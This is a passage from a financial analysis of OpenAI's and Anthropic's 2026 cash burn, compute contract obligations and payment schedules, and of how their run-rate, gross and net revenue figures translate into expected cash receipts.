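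The adjusted loss leaves out pay in shares, which had risen to $2.6 billion for the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding it gives $13.5 billion, the operating loss that the Financial Times reported in early December. Both figures cover the same quarter, so the larger one does not mean that OpenAI's finances got worse between the two stories.

For shareholders, $13.5 billion is the better figure, because pay in shares reduces what they own. For solvency it makes more sense to start from $10.9 billion, since the other $2.6 billion used little or no cash. The matching figure for Anthropic is its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, not its operating loss of $567 million. But $10.9 billion is still not OpenAI's burn. To get there, an analyst would need:

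- the interest OpenAI received on its cash and paid on its borrowing
- the depreciation within its costs
- the gap between the revenue it recorded and the money customers paid, which depends on annual subscriptions and unpaid invoices
- the change in its unpaid bills, any advance payments to suppliers, and any computing it paid for with credits or shares
- its purchases of chips, other equipment and buildings

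Without these, we can't tell whether the cash burn was larger or smaller than the loss. In 2025 OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of around $13 billion, which implies an operating loss of about $21 billion, but it burned $8 billion in cash. At the same ratio, the third quarter's $13.5 billion loss would mean a burn of about $5 billion. OpenAI's forecast for 2026 makes that very unlikely.

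### Why an average misleads

In February 2026, OpenAI expected to burn about $25 billion that year, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026). The Information reported on 1 December that the forecast had risen to $45 billion, with another $40 billion expected in 2027. Spending had sped up in the second half of 2026.

The first quarter gave no hint of this. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion, and multiplying that by four gives less than $15 billion for the year, comfortably inside the February forecast. For the $45 billion forecast to be right, the other three quarters have to total $41.3 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how that divides between them, but if the burn rose by the same amount each quarter, the year would look like this:

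| 2026 | Cash burn | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter (reported) | $3.7bn | $15bn |
| Second quarter (illustration) | $8.7bn | $35bn |
| Third quarter (illustration) | $13.8bn | $55bn |
| Fourth quarter (illustration) | $18.8bn | $75bn |

Burn averages $3.75 billion a month over the year, but $6.3 billion a month in the last quarter of the illustration. An analyst who used the yearly average to calculate how long OpenAI's cash will last from January 2027 would be far too optimistic, unless they had good reason to expect spending to drop.

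OpenAI expects something close to that. A burn of $40 billion in 2027 is $10 billion a quarter, little more than half the final rate in the illustration. The second half of 2026 may include large one-off payments, such as deposits on future capacity. The forecast also relies on revenue tripling next year, as Dina reports. If revenue falls short while the computing bills arrive on schedule, the burn will be higher.

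OpenAI also appears to be burning cash faster than it records adjusted losses, the opposite of 2025. Those losses totaled $21.0 billion for the second and third quarters. To match the burn forecast, the fourth-quarter loss would have to be $20.3 billion, nearly double the third quarter's. More probably, OpenAI is spending some of the cash on things that have not yet reached the income statement. Advance payments for computing, equipment purchases and the settlement of older bills would all fit. 金融界 lists a custom chip, code-named Jalapeno, and consumer hardware among the projects adding to OpenAI's need for money.

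A rapid change can also make an average too pessimistic. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 10% for the first half of 2026, but the quarterly margin rose from about −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second. The half-year figure therefore understated how well the business was doing by June. It also didn't show the decline that followed, when revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third.

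### The forecasts OpenAI has missed

The longest forecast comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to a Financial Times report recounted in Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In May the company had projected about $305 billion for the same years.

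| Made in | Period | Forecast burn | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2026 | $25bn | Missed by about $20bn |
| May 2026 | 2026–2030 | $305bn | Lowered in July |
| July 2026 | 2026–2030 | $278bn | Too early to judge |
| December 2026 | 2026 | $45bn | Year nearly over |
| December 2026 | 2027 | $40bn | Too early to judge |

Only the February forecast has clearly failed, and by a wide margin. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 rose by roughly $5 billion over the same months, so weak sales can't explain the extra $20 billion of burn. Its spending must be running around $25 billion above the original plan, assuming customers pay about as promptly as it expected.

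OpenAI has also abandoned its public target for computing spending. In February it told investors to expect around $600 billion by 2030, but the July presentation had $856 billion. Stan cautions that the July figure includes infrastructure and the February one may not, which could explain some of the difference.

OpenAI's projected burn fell by $27 billion between May and July even though its computing bill had risen sharply. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction, because free cash flow leaves out what they spend. OpenAI will repay them through charges for using the data centres, and some of those charges may fall due after 2030, outside the forecast. Such arrangements can lower the projected five-year burn without reducing what OpenAI will eventually owe.

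The December forecasts cover 2026 and 2027 and account for $85 billion of the July total. That leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year, so by OpenAI's own numbers the annual burn would rise after 2027. The total may also be out of date. If the July presentation still assumed a burn of $25 billion for 2026, the extra $20 billion would bring it to $298 billion, close to the May figure. OpenAI missed its one-year forecast by 80%, so its five-year forecast, which it showed to a prospective business partner, deserves even less trust.

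## Listing compute obligations and when they fall due

A lab's recent cash burn excludes payments it has already agreed to make in later years. At a frontier lab, nearly all of these payments are for computing, and they can be far larger than current spending. Anthropic's computing cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and by November it had signed contracts worth about $900 billion. That total is of little use until the analyst separates firm contracts from cancellable ones and works out when the payments fall due.

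### Four kinds of contract

In a cloud purchase agreement, the lab promises to spend a minimum amount with a provider such as Amazon or Google over several years. The provider owns the machines, and the lab pays for what it uses. If it uses less than the minimum, it pays the difference, called a true-up in the contracts. A lab that promised to spend $10 billion and used only $7 billion of computing would owe the remaining $3 billion. The lab can usually end the agreement early only if the provider seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach.

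Under an equipment lease, a lab rents particular chips for a fixed term, often from a company that borrowed money to buy them. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom run for five years, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A lessor that borrowed to buy the chips needs the rent to repay its lenders, so it has good reason to refuse to end the lease early.

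The lab may be able to put off paying the rent in cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of quarterly rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. After five years, a $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion. Using the notes would make Anthropic's cash flow look better while they lasted, but its debts would grow.

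Dedicated data centres have the longest contracts. The lab commits to a building and its power supply, and leases the chips separately. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. Its partners secure the land and power and run the sites, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Some of the power and building contracts last 20 years, with prices that rise every year, and Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. It also pays for fuel, with no cap on the cost. One example is a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, which Cape Fear Advisors found in a July filing by TeraWulf, a data centre operator.

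A lab that wanted to shrink could let its five-year chip leases run out and still owe 15 years of payments on the buildings. Unlike the landlord of an ordinary office, the owner of a gas plant built to supply one AI campus may have no other potential customers.

Short-term rental is the most flexible kind, since the lab can stop renewing, but it costs more. Some longer contracts belong here too because they can be ended on short notice, such as Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, which has a 90-day notice clause. Forlini reports that the two companies signed a series of deals between May and October 2026 worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. If the later deals have the same notice clause, only a small part of that total is a firm obligation.

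### Why the balance sheet shows so little

Obligations to pay for future cloud services aren't on the balance sheet because a company generally records a liability only once it has received something it hasn't yet paid for.

A lab records a lease as a liability, equal to the present value of its future fixed payments, on the day the owner makes the chips or building available. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases begin between 2026 and 2028, and as they do, Anthropic's reported liabilities will rise, probably by hundreds of billions of dollars, even if it signs nothing new. An investor who looks only at the balance sheet may therefore see some of these obligations as much as two years late.

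A company can leave leases of a year or less off its balance sheet, and it generally leaves off payments that vary with use, such as fuel for a power plant. Guarantees are also easy to miss. For example, Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data centre company's contract to buy power, and would have to pay only if that company didn't.

Other companies have done much of the borrowing. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases and five data centres from the developer Fluidstack. The borrowers are relying on Anthropic's rent to repay it. Global Data Center Hub compares the lab to a store chain that signs a 20-year lease before the mall is built, so that the developer can use the lease to get a loan.

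For a company that files with the SEC, analysts can find compute obligations in the notes on commitments and leases, and in the section where managers discuss liquidity. The note on subsequent events matters just as much, because it covers contracts signed after the accounts closed. In Anthropic's October prospectus, agreements made or amended after 30 June added about $245 billion of minimum obligations, nearly as much as all the purchase commitments the company had in June. Companies sometimes attach the contracts as exhibits, though Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out many of the prices.

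### Why Anthropic has so many totals

Within a month, reports gave at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments, ranging from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The company signed new contracts during that time, but most of the spread comes from differences in what each total includes.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475bn | 26 October | Cloud agreements only |
| $542bn to $567bn | 26 October | $417bn of contracts, plus an estimate for chips in 2028 to 2031 |
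| $637bn | 26 October | Probably cloud agreements plus chip leases from Broadcom |
| Up to $750bn | 21 and 26 October | Cloud agreements and chip leases, apparently with up to $150bn not yet fixed |
| $895.4bn | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases signed up to the filing |
| $900.9bn | 10 November | The same, updated |

At least $389.9 billion of the $475 billion that Kahn reported was for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The remaining $85 billion or so was for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips. The $389.9 billion matches the October minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which came to $269.4 billion, plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. So even the narrow $475 billion total includes both money that Anthropic must pay and money that it may be able to avoid paying.

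Forlini's range starts from $417 billion and adds an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic left the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount isn't fixed. Forlini wrongly dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, when Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started.

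The $637 billion comes from *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article by The Culled Criterion's "AI-assisted" editorial staff. The figure is almost exactly the sum of the cloud agreements and $161 billion of Broadcom leases, so it is probably sound for the obligations it covers, but it leaves out most of the spending on dedicated buildings and power.

The $750 billion figure first appeared in coverage of a draft prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, breaks it down by supplier, including up to $150 billion that was still under negotiation. Kahn reached the same figure when Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, by adding chip leases to the $475 billion. Kahn's total probably also includes the $150 billion TPU estimate, since $475 billion, Forlini's $125.2 billion of five-year rent and $150 billion add up to about $750 billion. Treating the total as debt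 would therefore include up to $150 billion that Anthropic had not yet promised to pay.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October and gave it as $895.4 billion on 2 November. According to Rijo, the figure covers purchase commitments and leases signed by 30 September and those signed since, almost all for computing and infrastructure. It is the best of these totals because it comes from the company and covers every type of contract. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. Part of the change may be due to an increase in Microsoft's minimum from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion.

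The October prospectus lists purchase commitments of $265.6 billion, leases of $321.4 billion and later agreements of $245 billion. These add up to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that they overlap, so the sum isn't a reliable total.

Even the best total, $900.9 billion, needs two adjustments. Souissi (2026), in *L'IPO d'Anthropic, argent et pouvoir*, reports from the 17 November amendment that $186.2 billion of it is subject to cancellation or conditions, which leaves about $715 billion that Anthropic can't easily escape. Anthropic expects to spend another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount. Most of that must be the TPU estimate, and an AMD deal for more than $20 billion probably accounts for the rest. Spending under these agreements should be left out of a test of whether Anthropic could survive a bad year, but included in a forecast of what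 it will spend if all goes well.

### When Anthropic's payments fall due

Anthropic expects to pay its $900.9 billion in compute commitments over about 19 years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, that Anthropic will incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and that substantially all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

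The $451.6 billion almost certainly includes the $70.7 billion, because the 12 months end in September 2027 and everything outside the $451.6 billion comes in 2031 or later. The wording leaves slight doubt, since one amount is "due" and the other "incurred", and a company can incur a cost in one quarter and pay it in the next. But that would shift only a few billion dollars between periods. If the two amounts were separate, Anthropic would owe $522 billion before 2031.

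| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

The hardest years for Anthropic are late 2027 to 2030, when its average annual bill will be about 65% higher than in the coming year. The coming year's bill is itself about 80% higher than annualized third-quarter computing costs. Payments will probably also rise between late 2027 and 2030 as more buildings and chips come into service, so the 2030 bill could be well above $117 billion.

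The average after 2030 is low because most of the remaining obligations will be long contracts for buildings, power and cloud minimums. It is therefore a minimum cost of keeping the sites. Anthropic will have to replace its chips several times before 2045 and hasn't signed those contracts yet, so staying competitive would cost much more.

Anthropic may be able to reduce its obligations before 2030 by ending the cancellable contracts, though not all of their terms are public. If SpaceX's deals, which run only to 2029, are the main item in the $186.2 billion, Anthropic could avoid a good part of its bill in the most expensive years. But it would lose the computing capacity too, and SpaceX could also end the May agreement.

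### The minimums, and what happens if capacity arrives late

Anthropic's firmest obligations are its minimum commitments to the three big cloud providers. The dates and terms below come from the summary of the 2 November amendment in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), with Microsoft's amount updated to Souissi's figure.

| Provider | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
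|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $47.2bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1bn |

Together they come to $278.5 billion, an average of about $35 billion a year. Anthropic's spending will probably start below that average and grow as the providers build capacity.

Anthropic must pay these amounts even if it has no use for the computing, but only if the providers supply it. The Microsoft contract explicitly allows Anthropic to cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned.

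A delivery delay can help or hurt solvency. Anthropic keeps its cash for longer and may be able to drop part of the obligation, but it has less computing to sell. If customers are waiting, it has to turn them away or rent capacity elsewhere at short notice for a higher price. A delay therefore helps the lab only when demand is weak, and a forecast that combines late deliveries with strong revenue should include the cost of replacement capacity.

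### OpenAI's plans and OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have no equivalent of Anthropic's table. They rely on large figures that OpenAI or its partners have announced or that have leaked, and most of these figures are for planned spending.

| Date | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4tn over eight years | Commitments as described by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
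| February 2026 | About $600bn by 2030 | Spending target given to investors |
| July 2026 | $856bn by 2030 | Projection in a presentation for a computing deal |
| Early December 2026 | About $750bn | Total in press reports |

Altman called the $1.4 trillion "commitments", but the total included deals at very different stages. The Nvidia deal, one of the best known, was only a letter of intent at the time. In a solvency analysis, the figure is best treated as an ambition from late 2025.

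OpenAI's cut from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion was smaller than the totals suggest, because the first figure covers eight years and the second covers five. If spread evenly, the $1.4 trillion would include $875 billion in the first five years, so the cut was closer to $275 billion than $800 billion, and smaller still if OpenAI had planned to spend more in the later years. By that measure, the July projection of $856 billion may have brought OpenAI most of the way back to its original plans.

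AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in signed AI computing deals for OpenAI as of mid-November, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic totaled $248 billion, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI if Anthropic's share is its $110 billion minimum. The December figure of about $750 billion is close to AIStockWire's count, so it probably also describes contracts rather than a reduction from the July projection of $856 billion.

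AIStockWire's count is the most useful starting point for OpenAI, but it counts contracts at their full stated value, including those that give only a maximum. It also doesn't show how much OpenAI could cancel, because most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. For Anthropic, the same tracker lists $441.7 billion as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. We can't infer from the lack of a similar figure for OpenAI whether its contracts are easier to cancel.

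Information about payment dates is also incomplete. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's contract with Oracle would start in 2027 and last about five years, which would mean paying a single supplier an average of $60 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI's forecast burn for 2026. The payments will presumably start lower and rise, but if the report was right, a large part of OpenAI's bill will fall due in the years for which it has forecast its highest burn.

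### Checking a private lab through its suppliers

OpenAI's main suppliers are listed companies, and they have to report their remaining performance obligations, which are contracted sales that a company has not yet delivered or recognized as revenue. A lab's promise to pay is part of its supplier's total. (Companies often call a similar number their backlog.)

Oracle's remaining performance obligations, for example, rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the three months to August 2025. Few customers could have signed for that much at once, and the press soon identified OpenAI as the source of about $300 billion. Microsoft itself disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion it reported at the end of December 2025, or around $281 billion. That is somewhat more than OpenAI's $250 billion commitment from October 2025, presumably because OpenAI still had older contracts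 to use up. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips, had a backlog of $55.6 billion in September 2025, and its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. These balances are about a year old, so a current estimate should start from the suppliers' latest quarterly reports.

Sean reports that Amazon had a cloud backlog of roughly $578 billion on 30 September 2026. Anthropic's $110 billion minimum equals about 19% of that backlog.

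The method works best for spotting a large change or testing whether a reported contract is plausible. If the press reports a $300 billion deal and the supplier's total hardly moves, the deal is probably unsigned, conditional or easy to cancel, because accounting rules exclude contracts that the customer can leave without a substantial penalty.

Other companies' filings are much less useful for compiling a complete list of a lab's obligations. Anthropic offers a rare test because both sides of its contracts are now partly public. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the SEC in 2026. It found 18 relationships. Both sides named only four of them (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX), Anthropic alone named eight, the other company alone named four, and neither named the remaining two. A researcher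 with only the other companies' filings would therefore have found eight of the 18 by name. Researchers studying OpenAI are in that position.

Some of the missing obligations are large. Akamai, which runs a network of servers for delivering websites, disclosed about $11.6 billion of business from Anthropic that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention by name. Suppliers' filings can also omit deals. Cape Fear Advisors found an Anthropic deal with CoreWeave that is missing from CoreWeave's SEC filings. Privately held suppliers, such as Lambda, may publish nothing.

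A supplier's total can also overstate what the lab must pay. In the spring, The Decoder relayed a report that Anthropic had committed $200 billion to Google over five years, more than 40% of Google's backlog of over $460 billion. Anthropic's filing lists a minimum of $121.3 billion over more than seven years. The $200 billion probably included some TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to use but hasn't committed to pay a fixed sum for.

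Adding up several suppliers' backlogs can also count the same computing twice, because suppliers buy from each other. Microsoft rents chips from companies like CoreWeave and is the third-largest buyer on AIStockWire's list, with $70.9 billion of contracts. If OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing that Microsoft rents from CoreWeave, that computing is in both Microsoft's and CoreWeave's backlogs, though OpenAI will pay for it only once. The Decoder's report that OpenAI and Anthropic make up about half of a combined $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle is therefore a better guide to how much the cloud companies depend on those two customers than to how much the two owe.

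### Committing too much or too little

A lab that reserves too little computing may lose customers to competitors, and one that reserves too much may not earn enough to pay for it. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

Anthropic then grew far faster than its low case. Its revenue rose about twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company arranges computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it had to choose much of its capacity for the third quarter of 2026 during 2025. A cautious plan would not have reserved enough computing for that growth.

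Anthropic benefited financially from being short of capacity, up to a point. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had reserved. The same fixed costs would have reduced its margins if revenue had fallen.

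Short-term computing cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half of its total computing bill, and helped push the company into a $567 million operating loss. Anthropic has said only that this capacity cost "significantly more" than its long-term equivalent. If the premium was 13%, the same capacity under long-term contracts would have cost about $4.43 billion, and the saving would have erased the loss. If the premium was larger, long-term contracts would have produced a profit. The loss doesn't prove that Anthropic planned badly, because the quarter's donation charge alone was larger than the loss.

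Suppose a lab can reserve a unit of compute now for $1, or wait and rent it for $1.50 if it needs it. Reserving is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the unit is above two in three, because two-thirds of $1.50 is $1. The lab therefore minimises its expected cost by reserving enough for the 33rd percentile of demand, which demand has a two-in-three chance of exceeding. A more cautious lab that reserves only enough for the 10th percentile would minimise its expected cost only if renting later were about 11% more expensive than reserving.

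Anthropic's "significantly more" suggests a wider gap than that, so on cost alone it should have reserved more. The calculation also leaves out that idle chips are still useful for research and that short-term capacity may not be available at any price when every lab wants it, both of which favor reserving more. However, it treats a dollar lost in a bad year as no worse than one lost in a good year, which is wrong for a company that could run out of money. Paying too much for short-term computing cost Anthropic a profitable quarter, but reserving far too much could have bankrupted it, since its customers can leave much more easily than it can get out of its cloud contracts.

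It is hard to tell whether Anthropic is still as cautious as Amodei described. When he spoke, the company had at most about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases. Eleven months later it had $900.9 billion. Revenue grew at least as fast over a similar period, so the company may not be taking more risk in proportion to its size. But its bill will average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, and its annualized third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. If computing keeps taking 58% of revenue, as it did in that quarter, Anthropic will need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support those contracts. Even a plan based on low growth would have to assume that revenue triples. Anthropic could reduce the revenue it needs by cancelling the flexible contracts, and it could survive for a time on much thinner margins, but with the commitments it has signed in 2026,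 it is no longer safe if growth stops.

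## Turning headline revenue into expected cash receipts

Anthropic needs about three times its present revenue to pay for the compute contracts it has signed, and OpenAI is counting on a similar increase next year. The press usually reports a single annual sales figure for each company. That figure can be twice what the company recorded in its accounts for the year, and it may include money that a cloud provider keeps.

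### Run-rate and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company records in its accounts for services it has already delivered. Run-rate revenue is the sales of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. No accounting rule defines run-rate revenue, and some companies instead calculate it by adding up the value of their contracts for the next 12 months, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, 董's Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from October 2026.

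Anthropic's run-rate passed $9 billion by the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion. OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, half the run-rate it forecast for the end of that year. Such gaps are normal at companies growing this fast, because their latest month's revenue is much higher than their monthly average for the year. A run-rate is only a forecast that customers will keep paying at the latest rate for a year.

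An annualized revenue figure is less reliable when it is based on a shorter period. On 3 December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualized advertising revenue had grown from $2 billion to $3 billion in under a month. The Chinese business news site Huxiu (2026), in *OpenAI被困在增长里*, points out that the $3 billion was calculated from the sales of a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year in the US. OpenAI sold about $8 million of ads that day. If it sells a third less on an ordinary day, its annualized ad revenue is still about $2 billion.

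An analyst can check a run-rate against the quarter it came from. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported that OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the second. That annualizes to $40 billion, but OpenAI told investors that its run-rate at the end of September was about $50 billion. If September brought in a twelfth of $50 billion, or $4.2 billion, then July and August averaged $2.9 billion. A jump that large is possible, since OpenAI released its GPT-6 models in September, but it is risky to annualize revenue from the month of a big launch.

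### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times put it at about $50 billion, and a source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. The $20 billion gap comes from treating sales through partners differently, not from a loss of sales.

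Both labs sell some of their models through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a lab's model, and the provider keeps $20. A lab that uses gross accounting records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net accounting it records $80. If the computing for that customer costs the lab $30, the results are:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Provider's share, as an expense | $20 | none |
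| Computing | $30 | $30 |
| Left for the lab | $50 | $50 |
| Left, as a share of revenue | 50% | 63% |

The lab ends up with the same cash either way. Gross accounting gives it higher revenue and a lower margin.

Anthropic records the full amount of certain partner sales as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) quotes accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. The right starting point for judging solvency is $50 billion, because the other $20 billion never reaches OpenAI.

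A second $70 billion figure added to the confusion. The day after the Financial Times report, Bloomberg said that OpenAI expected a run-rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina (2026) recounts in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. That would mean growing 40% in three months from the lower figure. OpenAI is not on course to do so. Huxiu reports that the run-rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, after two flat months, and nearly 20% below the company's expectations for the quarter.

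The choice of method also changes how the two labs compare. At the end of September, Anthropic's run-rate of $71 billion was almost level with the other lab's restated $70 billion, but far above the $50 billion figure. Anthropic's run-rate then rose to $81 billion during October. According to 董, investors who tried to convert the figures to a common basis concluded that they lacked enough information.

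*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) found that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though the company does not disclose how much it pays each of them. If these partners kept as much as a third of the sales they handled, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would shrink to a rough lower limit of about $14.7 billion net, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic therefore probably kept more money than OpenAI, though its lead was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

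### How easily the customers can leave

About 80% ($13.1 billion) of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can leave at short notice.

The best measure of what Anthropic's customers have promised is its remaining performance obligations, which were about $10.8 billion at the end of June, according to Kahn. That is less than its second-quarter sales and equals about 12 weeks of revenue at that pace. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft run to 2033, and those to Amazon run to 2036. It has $70.7 billion of compute payments due in the year from October 2026, more than six times what customers had promised at the end of June. Anthropic has to pay the difference if it falls short of a minimum, but most of its customers would owe it nothing if they bought less.

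Even the $10.8 billion overstates the cash still to come. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that the total includes deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they have not yet used. Anthropic has already received that cash and will get no more when it later records it as revenue.

So far, customers have chosen to buy more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo, meaning that for every $100 customers were spending a year earlier, they were now spending about $900. Over the same period, the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900. This is strong evidence that businesses find the product useful, but customers who haven't committed to a minimum can cut their spending just as quickly.

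Spending on OpenRouter, where developers buy access to many companies' models, suggests how fast that can happen. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, took 23.9% of estimated spending there at one point, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had 5.9% at the same stage after its release. Between those releases, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at 40% of the price of its previous top model, and Opus 5.5 reached 33.4% in its fourth week. Developers can switch models very easily on OpenRouter, so these swings are larger than a bank or a hospital would produce. They still suggest that a lab's usage revenue depends on how its newest model compares with its rivals'.

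Anthropic is trying to make its revenue more secure by offering businesses discounts on usage if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. If many accept, the company will have more certain receipts but a lower margin on each sale.

OpenAI relies more on consumers, and on 2 December it announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. Subscribers usually pay in advance by card, so the money arrives quickly. Losing one subscriber also matters far less than losing a large business customer. But most can cancel in any month, and a person on a $20 monthly plan who uses ChatGPT twice as much pays no more, even though the extra use raises OpenAI's costs.

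### From a headline to a year's receipts

Suppose Birch, the imaginary lab, has grown and announces a run rate of $15 billion, based on December sales of $1.25 billion. An analyst wants to know how much cash customers will pay Birch next year if sales stay flat.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| December sales, multiplied by 12 | | $15.0bn |
| Remove a holiday advertising peak that the run-rate repeats every month | −$1.1bn | $13.9bn |
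| Remove a cloud provider's 20% share of $4bn in partner sales | −$0.8bn | $13.1bn |
| Remove services that customers paid for this year and will use next year | −$1.1bn | $12.0bn |

Birch should expect $12 billion in cash receipts, a fifth less than it announced. The last row assumes that these customers do not pay in advance again. If they do, receipts would be $1.1 billion higher. The total also assumes that no customers leave, so a cautious estimate would cut the usage-based part.

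When sales are flat, late payment has little effect on a lab's yearly cash receipts, because payments on last year's invoices make up for this year's unpaid ones. But if sales grow 10% a month and customers pay two months late, each month's receipts are 17% lower than that month's sales. The lab pays for the computing behind the current month's sales, so it can run short of cash even if every sale is profitable.

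### What a sale leaves after the cost of computing

Anthropic publishes its "compute efficiency," the revenue it earns per dollar of compute and infrastructure expense. The table shows this ratio since late 2025. The amounts for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are approximate because they come from subtracting published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute efficiency | Left after compute |
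|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.1bn | $2.9bn | 0.69 | −$0.8bn |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | about 1.4 | $1.3bn |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 2.08 | $6.0bn |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 1.72 | $7.1bn |

The ratio tripled over the first three of these quarters. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the business to an airline that leases aircraft and must start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not anyone is in the seats. Anthropic filled its capacity in the second quarter, as revenue rose 144% and compute costs only 64%. In the third quarter, compute costs rose 77% and revenue 47%. Anthropic still had $1.1 billion more left after compute costs than in the second quarter, which matters more for paying bills than the fall in the ratio.

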